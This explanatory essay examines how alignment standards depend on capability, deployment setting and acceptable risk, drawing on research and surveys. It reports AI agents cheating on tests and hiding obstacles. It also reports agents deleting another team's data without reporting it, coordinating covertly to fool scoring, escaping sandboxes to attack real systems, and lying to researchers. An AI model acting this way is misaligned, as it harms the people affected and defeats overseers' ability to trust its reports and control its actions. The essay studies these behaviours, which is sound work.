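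Greenblatt used the second meaning in his forecast. He gave a 70% chance that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced on work as demanding for the new models as his had been for the old ones, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and nobody can check an answer quickly.

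Hubinger and Greenblatt were also judging somewhat different things. Hubinger compared what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what a typical person would want, and said he would probably choose Claude. Greenblatt asked whether models do their work properly and report it honestly. A model could have good values in Hubinger's sense and still have learned bad working habits in training.

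### Changing the setting on purpose

Developers can sometimes improve a model's behaviour without retraining it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described two tests in which the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI said that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore report problems more reliably in Codex than in a product without those instructions.

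A larger experiment shows both the effect and the limits of instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. One did not mention cheating. Another told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

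The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating. The models also changed how they cheated, searching the web less and more often probing the computers that ran the test. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so some of those increases could be due to chance.

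A warning may work only against the cheats that its author thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in programming tasks, so that a computer can detect when a model takes one. Researchers can then test whether a warning also prevents cheats it doesn't mention.

Supervision can help too. OpenAI tested whether models using a computer would cause unintended harm, such as exposing confidential information or deleting data. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both did better when OpenAI added automated review and requests for confirmation.

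Review is less useful when the reviewer believes a misleading account of the work. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes missed cheating even when he told them exactly what to look for. Instructions and checks he tailored to particular problems solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, but they needed his judgement and slowed the work down.

Asking the model directly takes less work, and Greenblatt found that when he asked, Claude usually admitted that it hadn't finished a task. But AISI found that models in its cybersecurity tests did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Asking may therefore work well for one model and task but badly for another.

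An agent's behavior can also depend on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

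Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The effect also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A developer who tests each agent alone could miss these effects.

Agents can also end up in a setting that their developers meant to rule out. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring system. Agents in the test also escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

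### What tests can't show about untested settings

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

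An average can hide large differences between scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1% could mean that it cheated nearly every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or that it cheated occasionally in most of them. A company might avoid the problem in the first case by keeping the model away from one kind of work, but no such restriction would help in the second. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also publishes results for each of the 11 environments in which it ran the scenarios, which are more useful than the average to a customer whose work resembles only one or two of them.

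The averages are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in an average of 4.1% of runs, but the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leading models mean little. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the gap between it and the leading models is much too large for this imprecision to explain.

Ten days after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it "seems pretty misaligned to me". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he complained that the model often failed to work out what users wanted, went beyond its task and pursued whatever an AI grader would reward. He still found the model very useful when he could set up work to require little judgement. His verdict is compatible with Gray Swan's low score because he was judging a wider range of behaviour and use. Some of his complaints would also count as poor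 understanding rather than misalignment under Christiano's definition.

Low-stakes tests can still provide a warning. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a sign of worse trouble where the stakes are higher. Vaid's experiments offer some support for this view, since cheating spread from one problem to another. Faisal also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But a developer can't use this evidence to estimate how often a model that cheats on programming tasks would, for example, sabotage a power station.

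Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about untested settings. A model may never cheat on short tasks only because they are easy or because cheating would gain it nothing. Hubinger recommends testing models on records of real, high-stakes work inside AI companies, so that the tests are more like actual use. He warns that capable models may eventually recognise even these tests, because records of past work differ systematically from new work.

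Developers could instead allow only uses that resemble their tests, with narrow permissions and close supervision. That could make the required safety effort, D, much smaller, but it would also rule out some of the uses they most want. For example, Leike's automated alignment researcher would have to do long, open-ended work that people struggle to check, and Greenblatt found current models least trustworthy on that kind of work.

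## What outcome and how much remaining risk count as aligned enough?

The success standard is the outcome people must achieve before they call alignment solved or sufficient. It determines whether a system that is safe only because nobody trusts it with important work counts as a success or a disappointment. Carlsmith's standard combines safety, by which he means only avoiding loss of control, with access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases and faster science.

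Carlsmith defines both loss of control and access to benefits narrowly. Control is lost when rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. A system is rogue if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown. If people voluntarily hand power to AI systems and the result is bad, Carlsmith doesn't call that a loss of control. Access to benefits means only that some people could obtain them. A totalitarian regime that used superintelligence mainly for bad ends could therefore count as having avoided loss of control and gained access to the benefits.

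Carlsmith then describes three ways of not failing. People *avoid* the alignment problem, as they are doing now, if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can't safely get the most useful work out of them. For example, people might use the agents only for mathematics or only in a locked-down environment. People *solve* the problem if they build the agents, keep control, gain the main benefits and can safely get the agents to do what they are best at.

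Avoiding or handling the problem can still bring the benefits in another way, such as through large numbers of fast AI systems that are only slightly better than humans. If it doesn't, Carlsmith calls the result a "costly non-failure", which he thinks people should accept if necessary.

Avoiding the problem keeps the capability level c below superintelligence, handling it restricts the setting s, and solving it means aligning a superintelligence in a broad setting. Someone who counts all three as success will tend to call alignment easier than someone who counts only the last, even if they agree about every system. The first person may still expect a hard political struggle, since keeping everyone from building superintelligence takes effort that D doesn't include.

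### Stricter standards

Other people mean more than this by "solving alignment". Carlsmith lists five more demanding standards and gives his reasons for not adopting them.

| Standard | What it demands | Why Carlsmith does without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can go on safely to the most powerful AI agents that anyone could ever build | The first superintelligences can help with later ones, or warn that they can't make them safe |
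| Fully competitive safety | People can do this without falling behind rivals who take almost no care | Safety only has to be cheap enough for the competition that actually exists |
| Permanent safety | Loss of control never happens | Seeking this kind of finality means trying to control the future too tightly |
| Near-term safety | Loss of control doesn't happen in roughly the first few decades | It depends on what people do with an aligned system, and he wants to focus on the technical problem |
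| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection | He doubts that the main benefits require it |

Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment doesn't guarantee even near-term safety, which is a much weaker condition than permanent safety. One company could solve the problem in his sense when another company's rogue system was already loose, or when less careful rivals were too powerful to stop, and humanity might lose control soon afterwards. A government that halted AI development until someone had solved alignment by Carlsmith's definition could therefore lift the halt while the danger was still acute.

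He accepts this because he mainly wants safe, superintelligent help with the rest of the transition. He thinks people don't need to work out now how to control every system their successors might build.

### A low bar that is still hard to clear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, sets a far lower bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He would accept an AI that carried out one powerful engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He still calls alignment lethally difficult, even though he isn't asking for proof, certainty or perfect values.

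This is consistent because only his risk threshold is lenient. The task must still be big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his view, a company that builds a weak, safe system achieves little if a competitor builds a dangerous one six months later. His example of such a task, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. The system he has in mind is therefore superhuman at engineering and free to act on the world.

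People also have to succeed the first time they run a dangerously capable system, because they won't survive to correct a fatal mistake. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science would solve alignment if we had a century and unlimited retries. He also thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky's answer would hardly change if he tolerated less risk. He says that if people could make an AI less than roughly certain to kill everybody, they could probably get the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. On his view, D in the formula is enormous at a threshold of 50% and only a little larger at 5%. Cotton-Barratt suggested nearly the opposite, that a stricter threshold may demand far more effort when people have little idea how hard a problem is. Asking which system Yudkowsky means and how many attempts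 people get is more useful for understanding his pessimism than asking how much risk he would accept.

### Whether an AI's values must be exactly right

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no, but add that partial alignment would probably still be catastrophic. They think engineers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, and that the long-term future could be excellent without perfect alignment. But they say this would require engineers who knew what they were doing, and today's developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them and can't interpret the result.

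An AI might behave well 95% of the time now for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good outcome later. The percentage measures how often the AI behaves well, not how close its goals are to ours or what it would do if nobody could stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think slow progress would save us either. They argue that researchers can learn a lot from weak systems, but that the first system powerful enough to make a failure unrecoverable will differ from those in many ways. Researchers would have to deal with all the critical differences in advance, which they think would be very hard even in a mature science.

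Carlsmith is sceptical of a stronger claim, that a superintelligence's values must be exactly right. Roughly as he sets it out, the argument for this claim assumes that nothing outside the superintelligence can limit what it does, that nothing in its own motives, such as a rule against lying, restrains it from pursuing its long-term goals, and that it doesn't let people correct it or shut it down. It would therefore pursue those goals to an extreme, and unless they were exactly right, the future would contain almost nothing of value.

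Carlsmith takes none of these steps for granted. He thinks people can probably limit a superintelligence's options to some extent, that rules such as honesty can probably help keep it safe, and that people shouldn't give up the ability to correct it. He also finds the extreme version of the claim about fragile values counterintuitive, though he isn't sure what a moderate version would look like. The argument for complete alignment needs every step, so a good objection to any one of them weakens it. But his objections are only reasons for doubt, and they can't be tested on a superintelligence because none exists yet.

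His own standard still requires a good deal of an AI's motives. He wants superintelligences to help design their successors, so at least some of them must choose to keep those successors safe and useful, given the options they actually have.

Both sides therefore accept that alignment need not be perfect. They disagree about whether people could still correct a superintelligence whose values were slightly wrong. In a footnote to their remark about tolerance for error, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the essay *Intelligent (Usually) Implies Incorrigible*, where "incorrigible" means resistant to correction. If they are right, a small error could become permanent, and building an acceptable superintelligence would take a very large effort. If Carlsmith is right, people could find and fix some errors later.

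### Borrowing a limit from nuclear power

Agreeing on the outcome doesn't settle how much risk of failure is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, said in December 2025 that companies "need to make the AI systems millions of times safer", a remark that Transformer later quoted.

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. It puts the acceptable chance of extinction lower, at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, because extinction is far worse. It concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

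The same article gives three executives' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Dividing the lowest of these by one in 100 million gives ten million, which is well above Russell's figure. But the executives estimated a total chance, while Russell started from a yearly limit. Spread evenly over a century, 10% is about 0.1% a year, which gives Russell's 100,000 to a million. Spread over a decade, it is about 1% a year, which gives one to ten million. The same estimate of total risk can therefore produce either "100,000 times" or "millions of times", depending on the period it covers.

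The meltdown risk that Russell starts from is also uncertain. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives it as one in a million a year, ten times the earlier figure. Russell then makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, though extinction would kill about eight billion people. A limit that shrank in proportion to the number of deaths would be much stricter.

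The risk limits that could be borrowed from other industries vary widely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that US aviation authorities allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable chance per year ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators seem mostly to have copied their limits from one another.

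How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. US authorities used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk stayed about the same even though the new number is more than three times as high, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million. Likewise, an AI company that sets separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control can look stricter than it is, because the risks add up.

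AI also adds to existing dangers, such as cyberattacks. For these, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that AI causes. But they warn that if each company measures its increase against a world that already contains its rivals' systems, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own. Loss of control to AI is a new danger, so there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

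### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Koessler and colleagues think risk limits borrowed from other industries may suit AI badly, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. The alternative is to weigh AI's risks against its benefits directly. Charles Jones (2023) does this in *The A.I. Dilemma*, using an economic model of a society that must decide how much risk of extinction to accept for faster growth.

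A year of life in the United States is worth roughly $250,000, by a common estimate, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Suppose each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. The expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The 10% gain is larger, so society should use the AI.

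As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes worth more. If AI brings 10% growth but a 1% risk of death, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, the value of life rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. It has to rise from 6 to 10, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10% growth a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so the society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

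If risk aversion is 2, the value of life is 7x − 1, where x is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when x is about 1.57, and the total risk by then is only about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, which is more than the 10% gain, so the society shouldn't start.

Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. The limit is 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. David Dalrymple's latest estimate of extinction risk, 5% to 8%, is well below the first limit and slightly above the second.

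Medical progress raises the acceptable risk more than wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits for risk aversion of 2 and 3 rise to 29% and 26.5%. Even infinite wealth without longer lives would raise them only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Longer life has such a large effect in the model because people are then trading one risk of death for another.

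Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also ends everything that later generations would have done. Jones acknowledges this objection and says that accounting for it could lead to stricter limits. His model also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. If a few years' delay would cut the risk tenfold, a society could reasonably reject a risk today that is acceptable under the model.

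Even Jones's strictest limit for fast growth, 1.9%, is about two million times Russell's one in 100 million, although Jones's figure is for a single gamble and Russell's is probably a yearly rate. Much of that gap comes from whether the benefits are counted and how much people value them, not from anything about AI. Jones notes that poorer people, who have more to gain from growth, would be more willing to take the gamble than richer people.

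### What companies and regulators accept in 2026

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words and evidently regards "low" as acceptable. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which the company attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November it rated Mythos 5.2 "low" as well, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with more safeguards, and it is available to all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

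Readers can't compare "low" with one in 100 million unless they know what number "low" stands for. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its overall rating on a series of judgements that are also expressed in words. It calls unknown, severe misalignment that appears in every context "very unlikely", and says that Anthropic's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% would calculate a risk of 5% × 40%, or 2%. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1%, but keeps the 60%, would get 0.04%, which is fifty times lower. Both figures would be lower after allowing for Anthropic's separate claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

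Outsiders have checked this reasoning only lightly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review, though it removed nothing and they didn't change their conclusions.

OpenAI applied a different sort of standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. This standard concerns behaviour in tests,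 so a model could fail it without being able to cause a catastrophe, and a more capable model could pass it and still be more dangerous.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code commit to describing and justifying their criteria for accepting a risk, and to using those criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. But they must define measurable risk tiers in advance, so they can't quietly relax their standards just before a release.

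Those tiers describe what a model can do, and Koessler and colleagues also recommend relying mainly on capabilities for now. They suggest that companies first choose a risk threshold, then use it to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without further safeguards, and base most decisions on those capabilities. Estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues nevertheless consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the risk threshold. Russell likewise told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

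### How small risks add up

A limit on each use of a system means little until someone counts the uses. Let p be the chance that a single use causes the harm, and suppose that each use is independent of the others. One use goes by without harm with probability 1 − p, and n uses all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful use is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance of failure per use, is one in a million and people use the system a million times, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over n uses, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at least 0.99, so p can be no more than about 0.01/n, or one in 100 million for a million uses. A popular AI model may handle far more than a million requests, and the limit on p shrinks in proportion to the number of requests.

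The same formula applies to yearly risks. A 1% risk each year comes to almost 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. Russell's figure of one in 100 million a year comes to about one in a million over a century. A fault exactly at the aviation limit would have almost a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 100 million flight hours.

The thresholds in this debate therefore need their units beside them:

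| Source of the limit | Harm | Highest acceptable chance | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | Flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power, "broadly acceptable" | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million | Plant-year |
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | Year |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, fast growth | Human extinction | 4.9% | One-off decision |
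| Yudkowsky | More than a billion deaths | Just under 50% | One decisive task |

A limit per use suits harms that a single request can cause, such as a deleted database, while a yearly limit suits a danger that lasts as long as the systems are running. Jones's and Yudkowsky's limits are for a risk that people take once. Taking Jones's 4.9% risk with each of ten successive generations of AI would bring the total risk to about 39%.

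### When copies fail together

The formula assumes that uses fail independently, but copies of one AI model don't. Because the copies are identical, an input that makes one fail will often make the others fail too. Many users also ask similar questions, and an attacker who finds one harmful prompt can send it to every copy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that training has left a model with a hidden flaw. With the flaw, the model fails in one use out of 1,000, and without it the model never fails. The average chance of failure per use is still one in a million. But the chance of at least one failure over a million uses is about 0.1%, instead of the 63% it would be if failures were independent, because the model can fail only if it has the flaw. If it does have the flaw, people should expect about 1,000 failures over those million uses.

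Shared flaws therefore make failures rarer but more severe. That may be an improvement if one failure is enough to cause the full harm, but it is dangerous if the harm requires many copies to misbehave at once, as a takeover might. Shared flaws also weaken safeguards that rely on one copy to check another, because both may miss the same problems.

After a recoverable failure, developers can correct the remaining copies, so p doesn't stay fixed. Extinction would leave no one to make corrections, which is why Yudkowsky emphasizes the first attempt so strongly.

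An average failure rate can be misleading when the failures are concentrated in one kind of use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training. The search found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, or about one in 120 million. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. An earlier search had found three of the four among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000.

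The rate was higher still in another test, which AISI ran with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Multiplying one in 120 million by the expected number of uses would badly underestimate the danger in such a setting.

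This also limits what a developer can prove by testing. It takes about 3,000 cases without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, so a claim of less than one in 100 million would take about 300 million, all similar to the use in question. Anthropic's collection of transcripts is larger than that, but its first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for possible signs of internet access.

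## What do existing surveys and difficulty scales specify?

None of the best-known surveys and difficulty scales specifies a capability level, a deployment setting and a risk threshold together. Some specify the capability level and a few specify how much safety effort to assume, but they rarely mention the setting. In most surveys, respondents estimate how likely a bad outcome is, which corresponds to the residual risk, R, at whatever effort they expect. The scales instead describe how much work or what kind of method alignment would take, which is closer to the required effort, D.

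### The AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It tried to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions by writing to about 20,000 authors, offering $50 for taking part and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. About 15% of those it reached replied. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which let the survey cover more topics.

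The question on difficulty followed a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI will give people what they literally request, which may not be what they want. It read, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" Of those who answered, 36% said harder and 21% said much harder. More than half also thought the problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

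The phrase "advanced AI" could mean a good office assistant or a superintelligence. The item doesn't specify what the system does, who supervises it or how reliably it must behave. It also doesn't specify which other problems to compare alignment with. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make robots fold laundry may have a higher standard for "hard" than someone whose field has advanced quickly. Because the answer is relative, we can't infer from "much harder" whether people are likely to fail.

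Russell's argument also covers only part of alignment, the case where a system pursues the wrong goal because people specified it badly. A respondent who thinks the hard part is systems that hide their aims during training could call Russell's problem easy.

Elsewhere the survey is more exact, defining "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one question, respondents had to assume that such machines will exist and divide their probability among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This sets a minimum capability level but no maximum, because the question concerns the impact "in the long run". In a separate question, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of reaching that minimum.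 Someone who expects superintelligence to follow quickly is therefore judging a different system from someone who expects AI to stay near human level.

Another item specifies a year instead of a capability level. It asks whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% of respondents called this unlikely or very unlikely. A date makes the answer easy to check later. But respondents have to guess what AI systems will be able to do by then, so two people can give different answers because they expect different rates of progress.

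### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts often asked random groups about the same subject in different ways. The answers differed most when some groups were asked about tasks and others about occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but in all occupations only by 2116. This gap of about 70 years is strange, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

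Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and after respondents had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of harder cases.

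The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the number of years until machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming people at every task. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecasts reached a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. The difficulty item doesn't specify a capability level, so respondents have to supply one using forecasts like these, which can double when only the answer format changes.

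Answers to questions about extinction varied less. Three random groups estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", each with a different wording. The share giving at least a 10% chance was 47% when the stated cause was future AI advances, 51% when it was human inability to control advanced AI systems, and 41% when it was future AI advances within the next hundred years.

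Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question should not produce higher answers than the first. Since 1,321 people answered the first question and 661 the second, the four-point difference could be due to chance. The time limit should lower the answers, and it did; that drop is less likely to be due to chance.

All three questions describe the harm but don't specify the system or its setting. They also state no risk threshold, but they don't need one, because readers can compare each probability with the risk they would accept, which they couldn't do with an answer of "harder".

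Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They add that if small changes of wording can move the answers this much, even the average answer to a question may be inaccurate. They cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. Wording may affect AI researchers somewhat less, because they are more used to numbers.

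The survey's methods were still unusually careful. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that test respondents said aloud what they thought the questions meant as they took the survey. AI Impacts also checked whether people already worried about AI had pushed up the results. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. But thinking aloud mainly reveals questions that people misread, and respondents may still picture different systems if the final question doesn't name one. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ in October 2025.

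### Surveys of people who work on AI risk

Surveys of specialists are smaller, and one of them specifies how much safety effort to assume. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a two-question survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, of whom 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be drastically lower than it could have been, the first "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and the second as a result of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them ...". The median answers were 20% and 30%.

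A note explained that "enough" research in the first question meant a huge effort before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most subjects. The note's example was ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years, or two million person-years. Respondents were therefore estimating roughly how much lower R would be if people made that effort instead of the one they are likely to make.

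This makes a low answer ambiguous. To use invented figures, suppose an optimist thinks the extra research would cut the risk from 5% to almost nothing, while a pessimist thinks it would cut it from 95% to 90%. Both should answer about 5%. Bensinger included the second question partly because he expected some people to think that great danger would remain even after a huge effort. One respondent answered 26% and 66%, and said the gap was partly because alignment might be impossible.

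Respondents' comments show how much their answers depended on interpretation:

- One person answered 50% to the second question but wrote that the figure would be more like 15% on its most plausible narrow reading. The higher figure included futures in which people never build sufficiently advanced AI.
- Another would have lowered 56% to 38% if the words meant exactly what they said, because the people deploying an AI may themselves want something bad.
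- A third answered 15% to the first question on the assumption that researchers hand a blueprint to whoever builds AGI. If the researchers built it themselves, the answer would have been about 30%.

The respondent went from 50% to 15% by reading one sentence differently, without changing any belief about AI. That change is larger than the gap between many respondents' answers.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes a similar survey from August 2020, which was sent to 135 researchers and received 75 replies. Its question covered any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, so it was broader than Bensinger's second question. But the median answer was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's.

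Some of the difference probably comes from who replied. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, but only one of 43 in the earlier survey. Without MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's median was still 26%. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger asked for a number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

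Clarke and colleagues also asked other versions of the question. One covered only the next 50 years, and the median estimate was 5%. Another asked respondents to imagine that certain communities concerned about the long-term future did no further work on AI safety and governance. Like Bensinger's first question, that version concerns how the risk changes with effort.

AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on whether "alignment research is on track to solve alignment". *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that they generally did not think so. The survey statement leaves "solve alignment" undefined, and Carlsmith's list of standards shows how widely the possible meanings differ. At one point Berg and colleagues restate the result as a belief that research is not on track to solve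 alignment "before we get AGI", which adds a deadline. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and a solution to alignment in 20 could agree with the original statement but reject the version with the deadline.

### Newer surveys and polls

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did more to specify the capability level. His survey of 111 AI experts defined AGI as AI systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", possibly with other advanced abilities. AGI in this sense is superhuman in a named domain. But not every statement in the survey uses the definition. One is that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed. Someone thinking of today's chatbots has good reason to agree, much more than someone thinking of AGI as Field defines it. None of the survey's nine statements is about how hard alignment is.

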